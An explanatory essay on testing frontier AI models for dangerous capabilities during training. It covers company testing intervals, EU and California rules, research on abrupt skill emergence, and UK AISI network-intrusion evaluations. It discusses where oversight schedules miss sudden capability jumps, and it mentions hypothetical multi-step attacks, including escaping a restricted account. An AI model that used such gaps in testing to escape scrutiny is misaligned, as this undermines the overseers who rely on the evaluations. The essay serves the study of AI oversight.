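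The study gave its best score, a full mark, to a version of Anthropic's policy that still had the 4x and six-month rule. Version 3.0 came out a few months later, so that score no longer applies to the company's policy.

The study argues that dangerous capabilities may arise quickly and unexpectedly, so companies need safety margins and measures specified in advance. This counts against rules that require testing only after someone notices a jump, such as Google DeepMind's "exceptional" increase or OpenAI's "unexpectedly" large gain. The thorough test is supposed to reveal the jump, but under these rules a simpler signal has to reveal it first. A jump in hacking skill that doesn't show up in general benchmarks would not trigger a test. Naver's rule, which is triggered by a sixfold rise in performance, has a milder form of this problem, but the company also tests every three months regardless.

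### What the law requires

The EU comes closest to legally requiring tests during training. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 1e25 FLOP, which the example run passes on day 10. Developers can show compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025), as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done. Signatories must carry out a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. They must also run lighter evaluations throughout the model's life at "trigger points", which they define and justify in their own frameworks. The code lists time, training compute and stage of development as possible ways to define these points, but gives no values.

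A developer can therefore choose triggers that never apply during training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public document for the EU code and California's law, says that the company "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations, for example when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed. The framework covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, for some risks, internally. It also requires OpenAI to decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, though the company can skip an update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

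California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. These deadlines apply to reporting, so a developer could meet them without testing a model during training.

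The California law applies only to models trained with more than 1e26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning. The example run is slightly below this threshold, and according to McCandlish, so were most of the Claude models of 2026.

Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. The maximum fine equals the cost of half a day of the example run. It still gives developers a reason to promise only "regular" testing, because they probably can't be caught missing a test unless they committed to a specific interval, such as every 4x.

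New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's approach of published frameworks and incident reports, and it sets no testing interval.

### Testing more often as the run goes on

Unlike all the ratio rules, Hillebrandt's proposal of August 2023, a few weeks before Anthropic's first policy, would have developers shorten the interval between tests as training compute grows, and do so before the new model approaches the performance of the last frontier model. Early in a run with a new recipe, developers would pause and check how much the model had improved, first by its loss, then on general benchmarks and tests for dangerous behaviour. If the scores jumped, or suggested that the model would end up far beyond the frontier, training would stop automatically.

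The details of Hillebrandt's proposal are now dated. He suggested shortening the interval between tests exponentially after 1e22 FLOP, which the example run reaches in its first quarter of an hour, and never training beyond 1e26 FLOP. Frequent tests also produce false alarms. With 100 checkpoints and a 5% chance of a false alarm at each, a developer should expect about five needless stops, so Hillebrandt wanted statistical corrections for repeated testing. He also expected some skills to improve later than the loss does, so an early test could find no danger in a model that later turned out to be dangerous.

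The basic idea is still useful because it moves the same number of tests to where they matter more. Under the 2x rule, the developer would test the example run on days 12.5, 25, 50 and 100. A developer that instead halved the remaining time at each step would test on days 50, 75 and 87.5, and again at the end. Both schedules have four tests, but the second cuts the final gap from 50 days to 12.5. However, it leaves the model untested for the first 50 days. With the more efficient recipe described earlier, the model overtakes its predecessor on day 20, so the first test would come 30 days after it had passed anything the developer had tested before. The developer would therefore have to start shortening the gaps around day 20, and would need a rough estimate of effective compute to identify that day.

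## How abruptly do skills appear when checkpoints are closely spaced?

Anthropic's original 4x rule was safe only if dangerous skills grew smoothly with compute. The best public evidence on this comes from much smaller research models, and it is mixed. Some narrow skills went from absent to present within 1% to 3% of a run, equivalent to one to three days of the example run. Others seem to have built up more slowly. In one recent study, a score collapsed and recovered within 1% of the run.

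### Induction heads

Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever came after it. If a text has already mentioned "Dr Okafor", an induction head makes "Okafor" more likely after the next "Dr".

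*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 models through training at Anthropic. It measured how much each model gains from context by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gap grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training, then hardly changed for the rest of the run. Perplexity, roughly the number of plausible candidates for the next token, went from at most 14% lower at the 500th token than at the 50th to about a third lower. Induction heads formed in the same window.

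Olsson and colleagues put this window at maybe 1–2% of the way through a large run, so the change took about 1% of training. When they altered the architecture to make induction heads easier to form, the gain from context also came earlier and appeared even in one-layer models, so the two probably share a cause. However, they had only 15 checkpoints for each large model, which is probably too few to measure the width of such a narrow window.

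Later work has mostly confirmed that induction heads form early in training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found that they formed within the first 0.3–2.1% of training in three models of about a billion parameters. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports that in a small model trained on a single artificial task, the loss fell suddenly to almost zero as the heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%. The timing also depends on the set-up. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that in a simplified two-layer model, the time until the heads form grows with the square of the length of text the model processes at once, so doubling the length quadruples the time.

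Induction heads form early in training, when a model is far too weak to be dangerous, but they are the best-documented case of a general ability appearing suddenly in models of many sizes.

### Grammar and grokking

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT-base from several random starting points. BERT is an older kind of language model, with about 110 million parameters, that fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one. They tested its grammar with pairs of sentences, only one of which is acceptable. They planned runs of a million updates and analysed the first 300,000.

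The loss fell steeply in one stretch "spanning 20K-30K timesteps". If that means from update 20,000 to update 30,000, the stretch was 1% of the planned run. If it means the stretch was 20,000 to 30,000 updates long, it was 2–3%. Some attention heads first specialised in linking words that belong together grammatically, such as a verb and its object, and the grammar scores jumped shortly afterwards. When Chen and colleagues added a penalty that stopped the heads from specialising, the jump never came. Someone watching the heads would therefore have had a little warning before the scores jumped.

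In grokking, signs of a new skill can appear inside the model long before its scores jump. Power and colleagues (2022) described the effect in small models learning arithmetic from a limited set of examples. The model first memorises the examples and fails on new ones, then suddenly solves the new ones after many more passes over the same data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, summarises how Nanda and colleagues (2023) explain the jump. A general method develops gradually while memorised answers still determine the output, and scores rise sharply once the general method takes over.

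The review concludes that if a little more training can produce a new capability, testing intermediate checkpoints "offers limited assurance about the final model". The warning is reasonable, but grokking is weak evidence for how often this happens in large models. The small models in grokking experiments train on the same few examples many times, while a large pretraining run covers most of its text only once or a few times.

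### Pythia and OLMo

Pythia's 154 checkpoints let researchers look for similar changes in larger models. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tested Pythia models from the smallest to the largest on four simple tasks, such as working out from a sentence about John and Mary that John must be giving the drink to Mary. The attention heads behind this skill emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens into a 300-billion-token run, within about the first 3% of training, and the skill appeared with them or just after. Pythia's later checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart, so only about three fall in that window, which makes it hard to say how sharply any single model changed. Once a model had learned a task, it generally kept it, with small dips.

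*Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) compared the text that Pythia models produce at checkpoints 1,000 updates apart, using very short generic prompts, and found the fastest change at the start of training. The Pythia evidence alone might suggest that models change quickly in the first few per cent of a run and little after that.

Studies of OLMo from 2026 found changes much later in training. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) counted retrieval heads in 45 checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B. These heads fetch a specific fact from far back in a long text, and blocking them in the released model reduced its success at finding a hidden passphrase from 100% to zero. The count stayed near 100 for about the first 2 trillion of the 3.9 trillion tokens that the checkpoints cover, then rose about 3.5-fold to a plateau between 300 and 449.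 The checkpoints were on average about 86 billion tokens apart, or 2% of the run.

An abrupt change this late would matter a lot for test schedules, but the result comes from a single run by an independent researcher and needs to be replicated. It tracks the number of components, which may not match how well the model could retrieve facts at each checkpoint. That number also depends heavily on the counting method, since a separate count on the released model found only 87 retrieval heads.

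Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, asked OLMo-2 models questions such as which of two countries is larger, using 26 checkpoints for each of four model sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Early in training, the models tended to name whichever country the training data mentions more often. Later they favoured the country in a particular position in the question. The correct method appeared in the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion tokens, 8% of the 5 trillion in that stage of training, and in the 13-billion-parameter model after about 1 trillion. It never appeared in the two smaller models.

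Chan and colleagues also trained much smaller models, with 163 million parameters, on text mixed with practice questions. When practice questions made up 0.01% of the data, the model never learned to compare. At 0.1%, the correct method emerged around update 2,500 and then strengthened steadily, which looks more like a gradual change than a jump. At 1%, it emerged within the first 1,000 updates. Changing the mix of training data partway through a run could therefore make a skill appear earlier, or produce one that would otherwise never have appeared.

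Wide gaps between checkpoints can make it impossible to tell a slow change from a fast one. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested six checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B on prompts where the model should not copy a label because no label repeats. The model wrongly gave a label in 60% of cases at 315 billion tokens and in 13% at 839 billion. The two checkpoints are 13% of the run apart, so in the example run the change could have taken anywhere from an afternoon to 13 days.

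### Skills that come and go

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores that repeatedly collapse and recover, whereas the studies above looked for changes that last. The researchers tested OLMo 3 and Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, on short prompts that contain a tempting wrong pattern. In one test, the prompt gives 32 worked sums whose answers happen to run 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum whose answer breaks the sequence. A model that continues the sequence instead of doing the arithmetic gets it wrong. OLMo 3 32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

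Wen and colleagues tested several mundane explanations for the swings. Scores on ten ordinary benchmarks stayed stable across training, so the model was not getting worse at everything. The swings remained when they scored the probabilities of the right and wrong answers instead of counting correct ones. One more training update barely changed the results, which rules out jitter between updates. Averaging the parameters of five consecutive checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. They suggest that shallow and general methods compete for limited room in the model, and that the text in each stretch of training may determine which one prevails. In a small follow-up experiment, they chose training text to favour one method or the other, and the score settled in the intended direction.

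The checkpoint that scored 0% could probably still subtract. The prompt misled it, and a plainer prompt would probably have produced correct answers. In that case the collapse is mostly a problem of elicitation. Other results are harder to explain this way. Given facts about one historical figure but not the name, OLMo 3 32B identified the person about 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens onwards, but its accuracy on follow-up questions swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints.

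Differences between neighbouring checkpoints can also survive later training. Wen and colleagues gave the same mathematics post-training to two checkpoints, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that had done well on their tests and one at 4.9 trillion that had done badly. The earlier checkpoint then scored 36.3% on a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. A developer that tests only one checkpoint may happen to pick a weak one, and testing two or three neighbouring checkpoints would reduce that risk.

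Outsiders can see such swings only when a project publishes closely spaced checkpoints. OLMo 3 7B's are about 4 billion tokens apart, according to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), but Apertus 8B's are about 210 billion apart. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 has one about every 94 billion tokens, according to *Learning to Read Out* (2026). The collapse and recovery in the arithmetic test took 40 billion tokens, so five in a row could happen between two Apertus checkpoints without outsiders seeing them.

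The table gives each gap as a share of the run.

| Model and study | What changed | Gap between tested checkpoints | When it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, up to 12B (Tigges and colleagues) | Picking the right person in a sentence | 0.7% | Within about the first 3% |
| OLMo-2 1B (*A Circuit for In-Context Learning*) | Holding back an unsupported label | 13% around the change | Between 8% and 21% |
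| OLMo-2 32B (Chan and colleagues) | Comparing two countries | Widens during the run | From about 8% |
| OLMo-2 7B (Bayram) | Number of retrieval heads | About 2% on average | From about 52% |
| OLMo 3 32B (Wen and colleagues) | Arithmetic after misleading examples | At most 0.4% | Lost and regained within 1% |

### Is the suddenness only in the scoring?

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argued that extrapolating from the smaller models cannot predict such abilities. They compared models of different sizes rather than one model during training, but the dispute that followed applies to both.

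Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the sudden gains come from how researchers score the tests. If a test gives credit only for a completely correct answer, the score can stay near zero for a long time while the model steadily improves, then rise sharply. A score that gives partial credit, or measures the probability of the right answer, would rise smoothly.

If a model must get all 20 steps of a task right and its mistakes are independent, its chance of completing the task is p²⁰, where p is its accuracy on each step.

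| Accuracy per step | Success on all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 85% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 12.2% |
| 95% | 35.8% |

Accuracy per step rises by 15 points, while success on the whole task rises about thirtyfold. Two thirds of that gain comes from the last five points. If accuracy rose by half a point a day, those five points would take 10 days, the interval between evaluations in the earlier example. From one test to the next, the model would go from usually failing the task to succeeding a third of the time.

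Schaeffer and colleagues' point is useful for forecasting. A developer that scores each step can see that the model gets 85% of steps right and estimate how often it will complete the whole task at 95%, whereas one that scores only completed tasks sees a few successes in a hundred attempts. But when the harm itself requires all 20 steps, the risk can still rise abruptly. An attacker who has to get through 20 stages to reach a company's payment system would need 87 attempts on average for one success with a model that gets each stage right 80% of the time, but only about three at 95%. The attacker's success follows the right-hand column, even if that column is a misleading measure of learning.

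The calculation assumes that all steps are equally hard. Suppose instead that the model gets 19 of them right 95% of the time but succeeds at the other, say escaping from a restricted account, only 5% of the time. Average accuracy per step is then 90.5%. If every step had that accuracy, the model would have a 14% chance of completing the task, but its true chance is 1.9%. If it then learns to do the hard step 95% of the time, average accuracy rises by only 4.5 points, while the chance of completing the task rises from 1.9% to 36%. So partial credit gives a reliable warning only if testers look at the hardest steps separately. Real agents also notice some of their mistakes and try again, which raises the chance of success at every level of accuracy.

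There is also decent evidence that scoring doesn't explain every jump. Chen and colleagues found that BERT's sudden changes remained on continuous measures, and Wen and colleagues found the same for the swings they observed. A 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not all. For example, runs that differ only in their random starting point can fall into two separate groups.

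*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) makes a more theoretical objection to what it calls the "mirage" claim. Its example is a retrieval problem in which the model has to follow a chain of references. No model can solve it without a minimum number of layers. This is a good argument about model size, but it is less relevant to a testing schedule because the number of layers normally stays the same throughout a run.

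### How averages hide sudden changes

Suppose a benchmark covers 100 equally weighted skills, and each day of the example run the model learns one of them from start to finish. The average score rises in a straight line, by one point a day, whether that day's skill is finding security holes or conjugating Latin verbs.

The loss averages over far more than 100 skills. Olsson and colleagues note that many interesting behaviours, such as arithmetic, would make only a microscopic change to the loss curve when they appear. Induction heads caused a visible bump only because they help predict almost any text that repeats itself.

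Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for changes that the average loss hides. They trained a model with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers and recorded its loss on each of 5,000 answer tokens every 20 updates, or 0.2% of the 10,000-update run. They grouped the answers by the shape of their loss curves. This separated the answer's digits (hundreds, tens and so on) but didn't isolate the skill of carrying a 1 from the previous column. In the best group, only 51% of the answers involved a carry.

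They then split each answer's loss curve into parts, each caused by the parameters moving in a particular direction. When they grouped the answers by these partial curves, 97% of the answers in one group involved a carry. Learning to carry had therefore been a distinct event in training, although the total loss curves did not show it. Using the same method on a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, they found groups that matched particular grammatical constructions. The partial curves for some of these groups changed suddenly while the ordinary loss curve was smooth.

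Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough with a formula that picks the sharpest bend in a curve. Even a gentle curve has a sharpest bend, so the formula shows when a skill started to improve faster but not how abruptly it appeared. The method also needs frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, which they list as obstacles to using it on larger models. The main point doesn't depend on this method, though. One would expect a smooth loss curve whether a model learned thousands of skills abruptly at different times or learned all of them gradually.

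### What carries over to large models

Model size has little effect on when simple skills appear. Tigges and colleagues found that models of quite different sizes learned their four tasks after similar numbers of tokens. On the John and Mary task, the two largest models, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, were slower than the medium-sized ones. Size matters more for harder skills. In Chan and colleagues' comparisons, the 32-billion-parameter model learned them after less than half as many tokens as the 13-billion one, and the smallest model never learned them. A developer can therefore use a small model trained on the same data to estimate when a larger one will learn an easy skill, but not to rule out that the larger one will learn a hard one.

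Hardly anyone has measured how the length of a transition, rather than its timing, changes with model size. The closest evidence is from Olsson and colleagues, who found that the gain from context arrives between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in models of many sizes. If a transition takes a fixed number of tokens, it takes up a smaller share of a longer run. At an estimated six operations per parameter per token, the example run would train a trillion-parameter model on about 17 trillion tokens, or 170 billion a day. At that rate, a transition lasting 2.5 billion tokens would take about 20 minutes.

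The width may instead be a fixed number of updates. In a Pythia run, 2.5 billion tokens is about 1,200 updates. Large runs use more tokens per update, and at an assumed 50 million tokens per update, 1,200 updates would take about nine hours of the example run. Either way, a narrow skill could appear between checkpoints a day apart, let alone 10 days apart.

Model size had a mixed effect on the swings that Wen and colleagues found. Larger models relied on the misleading patterns less often, but still did so on harder tasks. Their scores on different data sets tended to rise and fall together more than those of small models. That would make a swing easier to notice in an average, but several skills could also change at once.

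None of this research tests dangerous skills. Picking the right name in a sentence or adding three-digit numbers is a single operation, whereas breaking into a network takes many skills, which the model probably learns at different times. Success at breaking in might rise gradually as the model learns each skill, or stay near zero until it learns the last one. The studies support either outcome. They also cover pretraining almost exclusively, and their results may not hold for reinforcement learning, where the training data, the size of the updates and the feedback are all different.

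## How much can a frontier model change between two tests?

No developer seems to have published dangerous-capability scores for closely spaced checkpoints of a frontier run. The closest public example is UK AISI's testing of two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. OpenAI has released the perplexity of its base models over time, as thezvi notes in *AI #197*, but perplexity doesn't measure skill at hacking or biology.

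Outsiders therefore have to infer the speed of change from the differences between successive models. By that method, the success rate on a broad set of tasks rises by only a few percentage points in 10 days of the example run. The public figures don't rule out much faster improvement in a single skill.

### A formula for the rise

Percentages are an awkward measure of progress, because scores flatten out near 0 and 100 even if the model keeps improving at the same speed. Odds avoid this problem. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, so a success rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and 50% means odds of 1 to 1. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of this ratio:

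log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

where p is the success rate. The value is −2.9 at 5%, 0 at 50% and 2.9 at 95%.

Epoch AI, the research institute that publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, uses log-odds to estimate a model's ability. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses a method from educational testing, in which a model's log-odds of answering a question correctly rise linearly with its ability, and each question has its own slope.

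Suppose that during training, every doubling of effective compute adds the same amount, b, to the log-odds of success at some dangerous task. Raising the success rate from 5% to 50% adds 2.9 to the log-odds, so it takes 2.9 ÷ b doublings. If b is 1, that is about three doublings, or nearly eight times the compute. If b is 3, one doubling is enough.

For a skill with a 5% success rate at one test, the table shows the success rate at the next test under each of the three ratios that developers once promised.

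| b | Next test at 2x | Next test at 4x | Next test at 6x | Compute needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 13% | 16% | 59x |
| 1 | 13% | 28% | 41% | 7.7x |
| 2 | 28% | 74% | 90% | 2.8x |
| 3 | 51% | 96% | 99% | 2x |

Under Anthropic's old 4x rule, tests would detect a skill with b = 1 while the model still fails at it most of the time. With b = 3, the skill would be almost fully formed when tested under that rule, and even under OpenAI's 2x rule the model would already succeed 51% of the time.

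Anthropic's 6x buffer between the warning level and the dangerous level depends on a guess about b. Suppose the warning level is 5% success and the dangerous level is 50%. A sixfold increase in compute is 2.6 doublings, so the buffer is the right size if b is about 1.1. If b is 2, the model reaches the dangerous level at 2.8 times the compute of the warning level, close to the 3x case in which the next test came too late.

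Each ten days of the example run adds fewer doublings than the ten days before. If b is 3, a skill at 5% on day 20 reaches 23% by day 30. A skill at 5% on day 50 reaches 10% by day 60, and one at 5% on day 90 reaches 8% by day 100. To go from 5% to 50% between day 50 and day 60, a skill would need a b of about 11. These figures assume that the recipe stays the same throughout the run, but developers change it during real training.

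Success on a long task rises faster than accuracy on each step, as the 20-step example showed, and this shortens the transition here too. An attack with 32 equally hard, independent steps succeeds 5% of the time when the model gets each step right 91.1% of the time, and 50% of the time when it gets each step right 97.9% of the time. Those accuracies differ by 1.5 units of log-odds, so with b = 1 on each step, the attack goes from 5% to 50% in one and a half doublings instead of three.

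### How steep are the measured curves?

Developers don't publish b for hacking or agent tasks, but several public figures imply a value.

The time horizons that METR measures give one estimate of how fast a model can change. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a given success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The first horizon is about 11 times the second, or 3.4 doublings, and the log-odds of success differ by 1.4 between them. Each doubling of task length therefore lowers the log-odds of success by about 0.4. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that METR's horizons have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024.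 If the whole curve of success rate against task length shifts at that speed, the log-odds of success on a task of fixed length rise by about 0.4 every 4.2 months.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete real research tasks on their own. From March to October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Those are gains of 1.0 and 1.3 log-odds units in seven months.

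UK AISI tests hacking with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. No model could complete its expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. If the best earlier model had a true success rate of 5% or less, the gain was at least 3.9 log-odds units in 12 months.

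Converting gains per month into gains per doubling of effective compute requires knowing how fast effective compute grew, which developers keep secret. If raw compute for the largest runs doubles every six months and better algorithms halve the compute needed every nine months (the rate Hillebrandt used), effective compute doubles every 3.6 months. The table shows results for doubling times of three and six months.

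| Evidence | Gain in log-odds | b if effective compute doubles every 3 months | b if it doubles every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's horizons, via AISI and The Decoder | 0.4 in 4.2 months | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| OpenAI, tasks of 2–4 hours | 1.0 in 7 months | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| OpenAI, tasks of 4–8 hours | 1.3 in 7 months | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| AISI, expert hacking exercises | At least 3.9 in 12 months | At least 1.0 | At least 2.0 |

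Measured hacking ability rose fastest here. That could be because hacking exercises are easy to grade automatically, so developers can use similar ones in reinforcement learning. Part of the rise could also come from the testing, since UK AISI now allows up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at an expert exercise. None of the rows covers biology.

A single value of b also fits the data rather loosely. When METR measured Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon set a record, but its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. So the model had become much better at long tasks but hardly more reliable at short ones, which means b was high for some tasks and close to zero for others.

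### The sharpest public jump

UK AISI's hardest tests simulate attacks on whole networks. In one of them, "The Last Ones", the attacker has to take over a corporate network in 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance. UK AISI estimates that this would take a human 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, completed 16 steps on average and never finished all 32. Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 later also finished in 3 of 10 attempts.

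The networks in these tests have no active defenders, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the results are weak evidence of how it would do against well-protected companies. But going from never finishing to finishing three times in ten is a large change between models for two months.

The jump looks less sudden after accounting for the increase in compute. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos costs about five times as much to use, which suggests that the model is about five times larger. If Anthropic also used five times the compute to train it, that is 2.3 doublings. Opus 4.6's ten failures are compatible with a true success rate of 5%, and a rise from 5% to 30% is 2.1 units, which makes b about 0.9. With a true rate of 1%, b would be about 1.6. Both values are in line with the table above. Price is a weak guide to size,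 since it also reflects what customers will pay, but the arithmetic shows that a large enough increase in compute can produce a striking jump between models without an unusually steep curve.

A few weeks later, Anthropic gave UK AISI a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished "Cooling Tower", a range no model had solved before, built around industrial control systems, in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that a later version of the same model can meaningfully change its estimate of what frontier models can do. The newer checkpoint also went to Anthropic's partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, so partners had a model that was better at hacking than the one in UK AISI's first published results.

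Going from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10 is a gain of 1.25 units. UK AISI doesn't say how much training separated the two checkpoints. If the newer one had 10% more effective compute, b would be about 9, which is close to the value needed for a skill to appear within 10 days in the middle of the example run.

Chance may account for some of this. Two equally good models would produce a gap of 3 or more in the newer one's favour at most about one time in eight, and the "Cooling Tower" result makes chance even less likely. Extra post-training is probably the better explanation. A model that already has the separate skills may need only a little reinforcement learning to stop giving up or losing track during a long attack. If so, the formula's way of timing tests is wrong for this stage of training, because a small amount of compute spent on the right tasks can improve the model far more than the same amount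 spent on more text.

Testers can also make a model's results jump without any training by letting it use more tokens. UK AISI caps its shorter hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under that cap, and all six every time without it. On the network ranges, Mythos Preview's results were still improving at 100 million tokens. A developer that gives its day-60 checkpoint a bigger token budget than its day-50 checkpoint could therefore mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

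### Anthropic's models are improving faster

The largest body of evidence on how fast models improve from one to the next is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, including scores for unreleased models. They found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, they thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

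*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong thread, puts the recent trend on METR's chart at about 29 points a year. That is 1.9 times the earlier speed, which implies about 15 points a year before. A six-month testing deadline would now allow about 14 points of progress, nearly the gap between GPT-4o and o1, instead of 7 or 8. Rules that count effective compute avoid this problem, at least on paper, because better algorithms bring the next test forward.

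METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It attributed most of the speed-up, roughly 80% according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but was very uncertain about this. If that is right, training recipes are now changing faster than they used to, and last year's runs are a poorer guide to when a skill will appear. METR warns that this kind of feedback, in which AI speeds up AI research, could cause extreme and risky capabilities to emerge suddenly.

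Outsiders can't check much of this. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded this makes METR's work harder to verify. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to the same article, METR said publicly that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration.

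Including unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7, and METR got a higher figure because it included newer internal models. Three of these finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. As thezvi observes, someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was one step up at Mythos and no change in speed otherwise. He adds that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. These people follow the subject full time and still forecast too low, which is a reason for caution about anyone's forecast of a particular run.

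Commentators disagree about what kind of change METR measured, and the answer affects when a developer should expect surprises. dprkay thinks the data fit a jump at Mythos, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. A jump like that comes from starting a much larger run, so the risky period is when the new model overtakes its predecessor during that run.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that the blogger began in 2024, has a different explanation. OpenAI's scores on the index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025. nostalgebraist asks why the second break should not be the same change in method, arriving later at a different company. Nobody credited AI research assistants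 for OpenAI's break, since the agents of 2024 were not good enough. On this reading the surprises would come in post-training, when a developer scales up a method that its earlier models hardly used. The argument is a good one, but it leaves METR's view standing as a possibility, because both causes could have contributed.

METR notes that the index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes tasks that call for judgement, and models did much worse on these. METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

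In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that agents manage much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark trends imply, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon on internal work grew far more slowly from June to October than those trends predicted. This is a strong objection to forecasts of fully automated research, but it is less reassuring about hacking, where success is easy to check because a break-in either works or fails. A plan for making a pathogen is harder to grade, so skill at making such plans might grow more slowly than skill at hacking.

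### Could a run still surprise its developer?

The case for gradual change rests on the measured slopes. With b = 2, the highest value for hacking in the table, a skill at 5% on day 50 of the example run passes 10% around day 65 and ends the run at 28%. A developer that tests every 10 days would see the skill rising, while one that follows the 2x rule would find it at 28% on day 100, still unreliable. On this view, surprises come mainly from leaving too large a gap between two models, and Anthropic's old combination of regular tests and a safety buffer was sound in principle, whether or not its numbers were right.

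A model could still gain skills suddenly between two tests, because b describes the average of many tasks, and an average can rise steadily even if each skill appears in a day. In the earlier example of a benchmark with 100 skills, if the model learned the skills at moments spread evenly over ten doublings of compute, the score would rise by 10 points per doubling. Around the middle of the range, that is a b of 0.4, which is in line with METR's horizons. A slope that shallow is therefore not evidence against sudden skills.

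OpenAI's figures can be read the same way. Its agents may have become somewhat better at every research task, or they may have gone from hopeless to reliable on about a quarter of them. Success rates in October ranged by type of work from 25% for writing code that serves models to users to 79% for monitoring training runs. GPT-5.5's perfect scores on UK AISI's longest tasks also hint that a model tends to succeed at a given task either almost always or almost never, although scores that high don't show how the model reached them.

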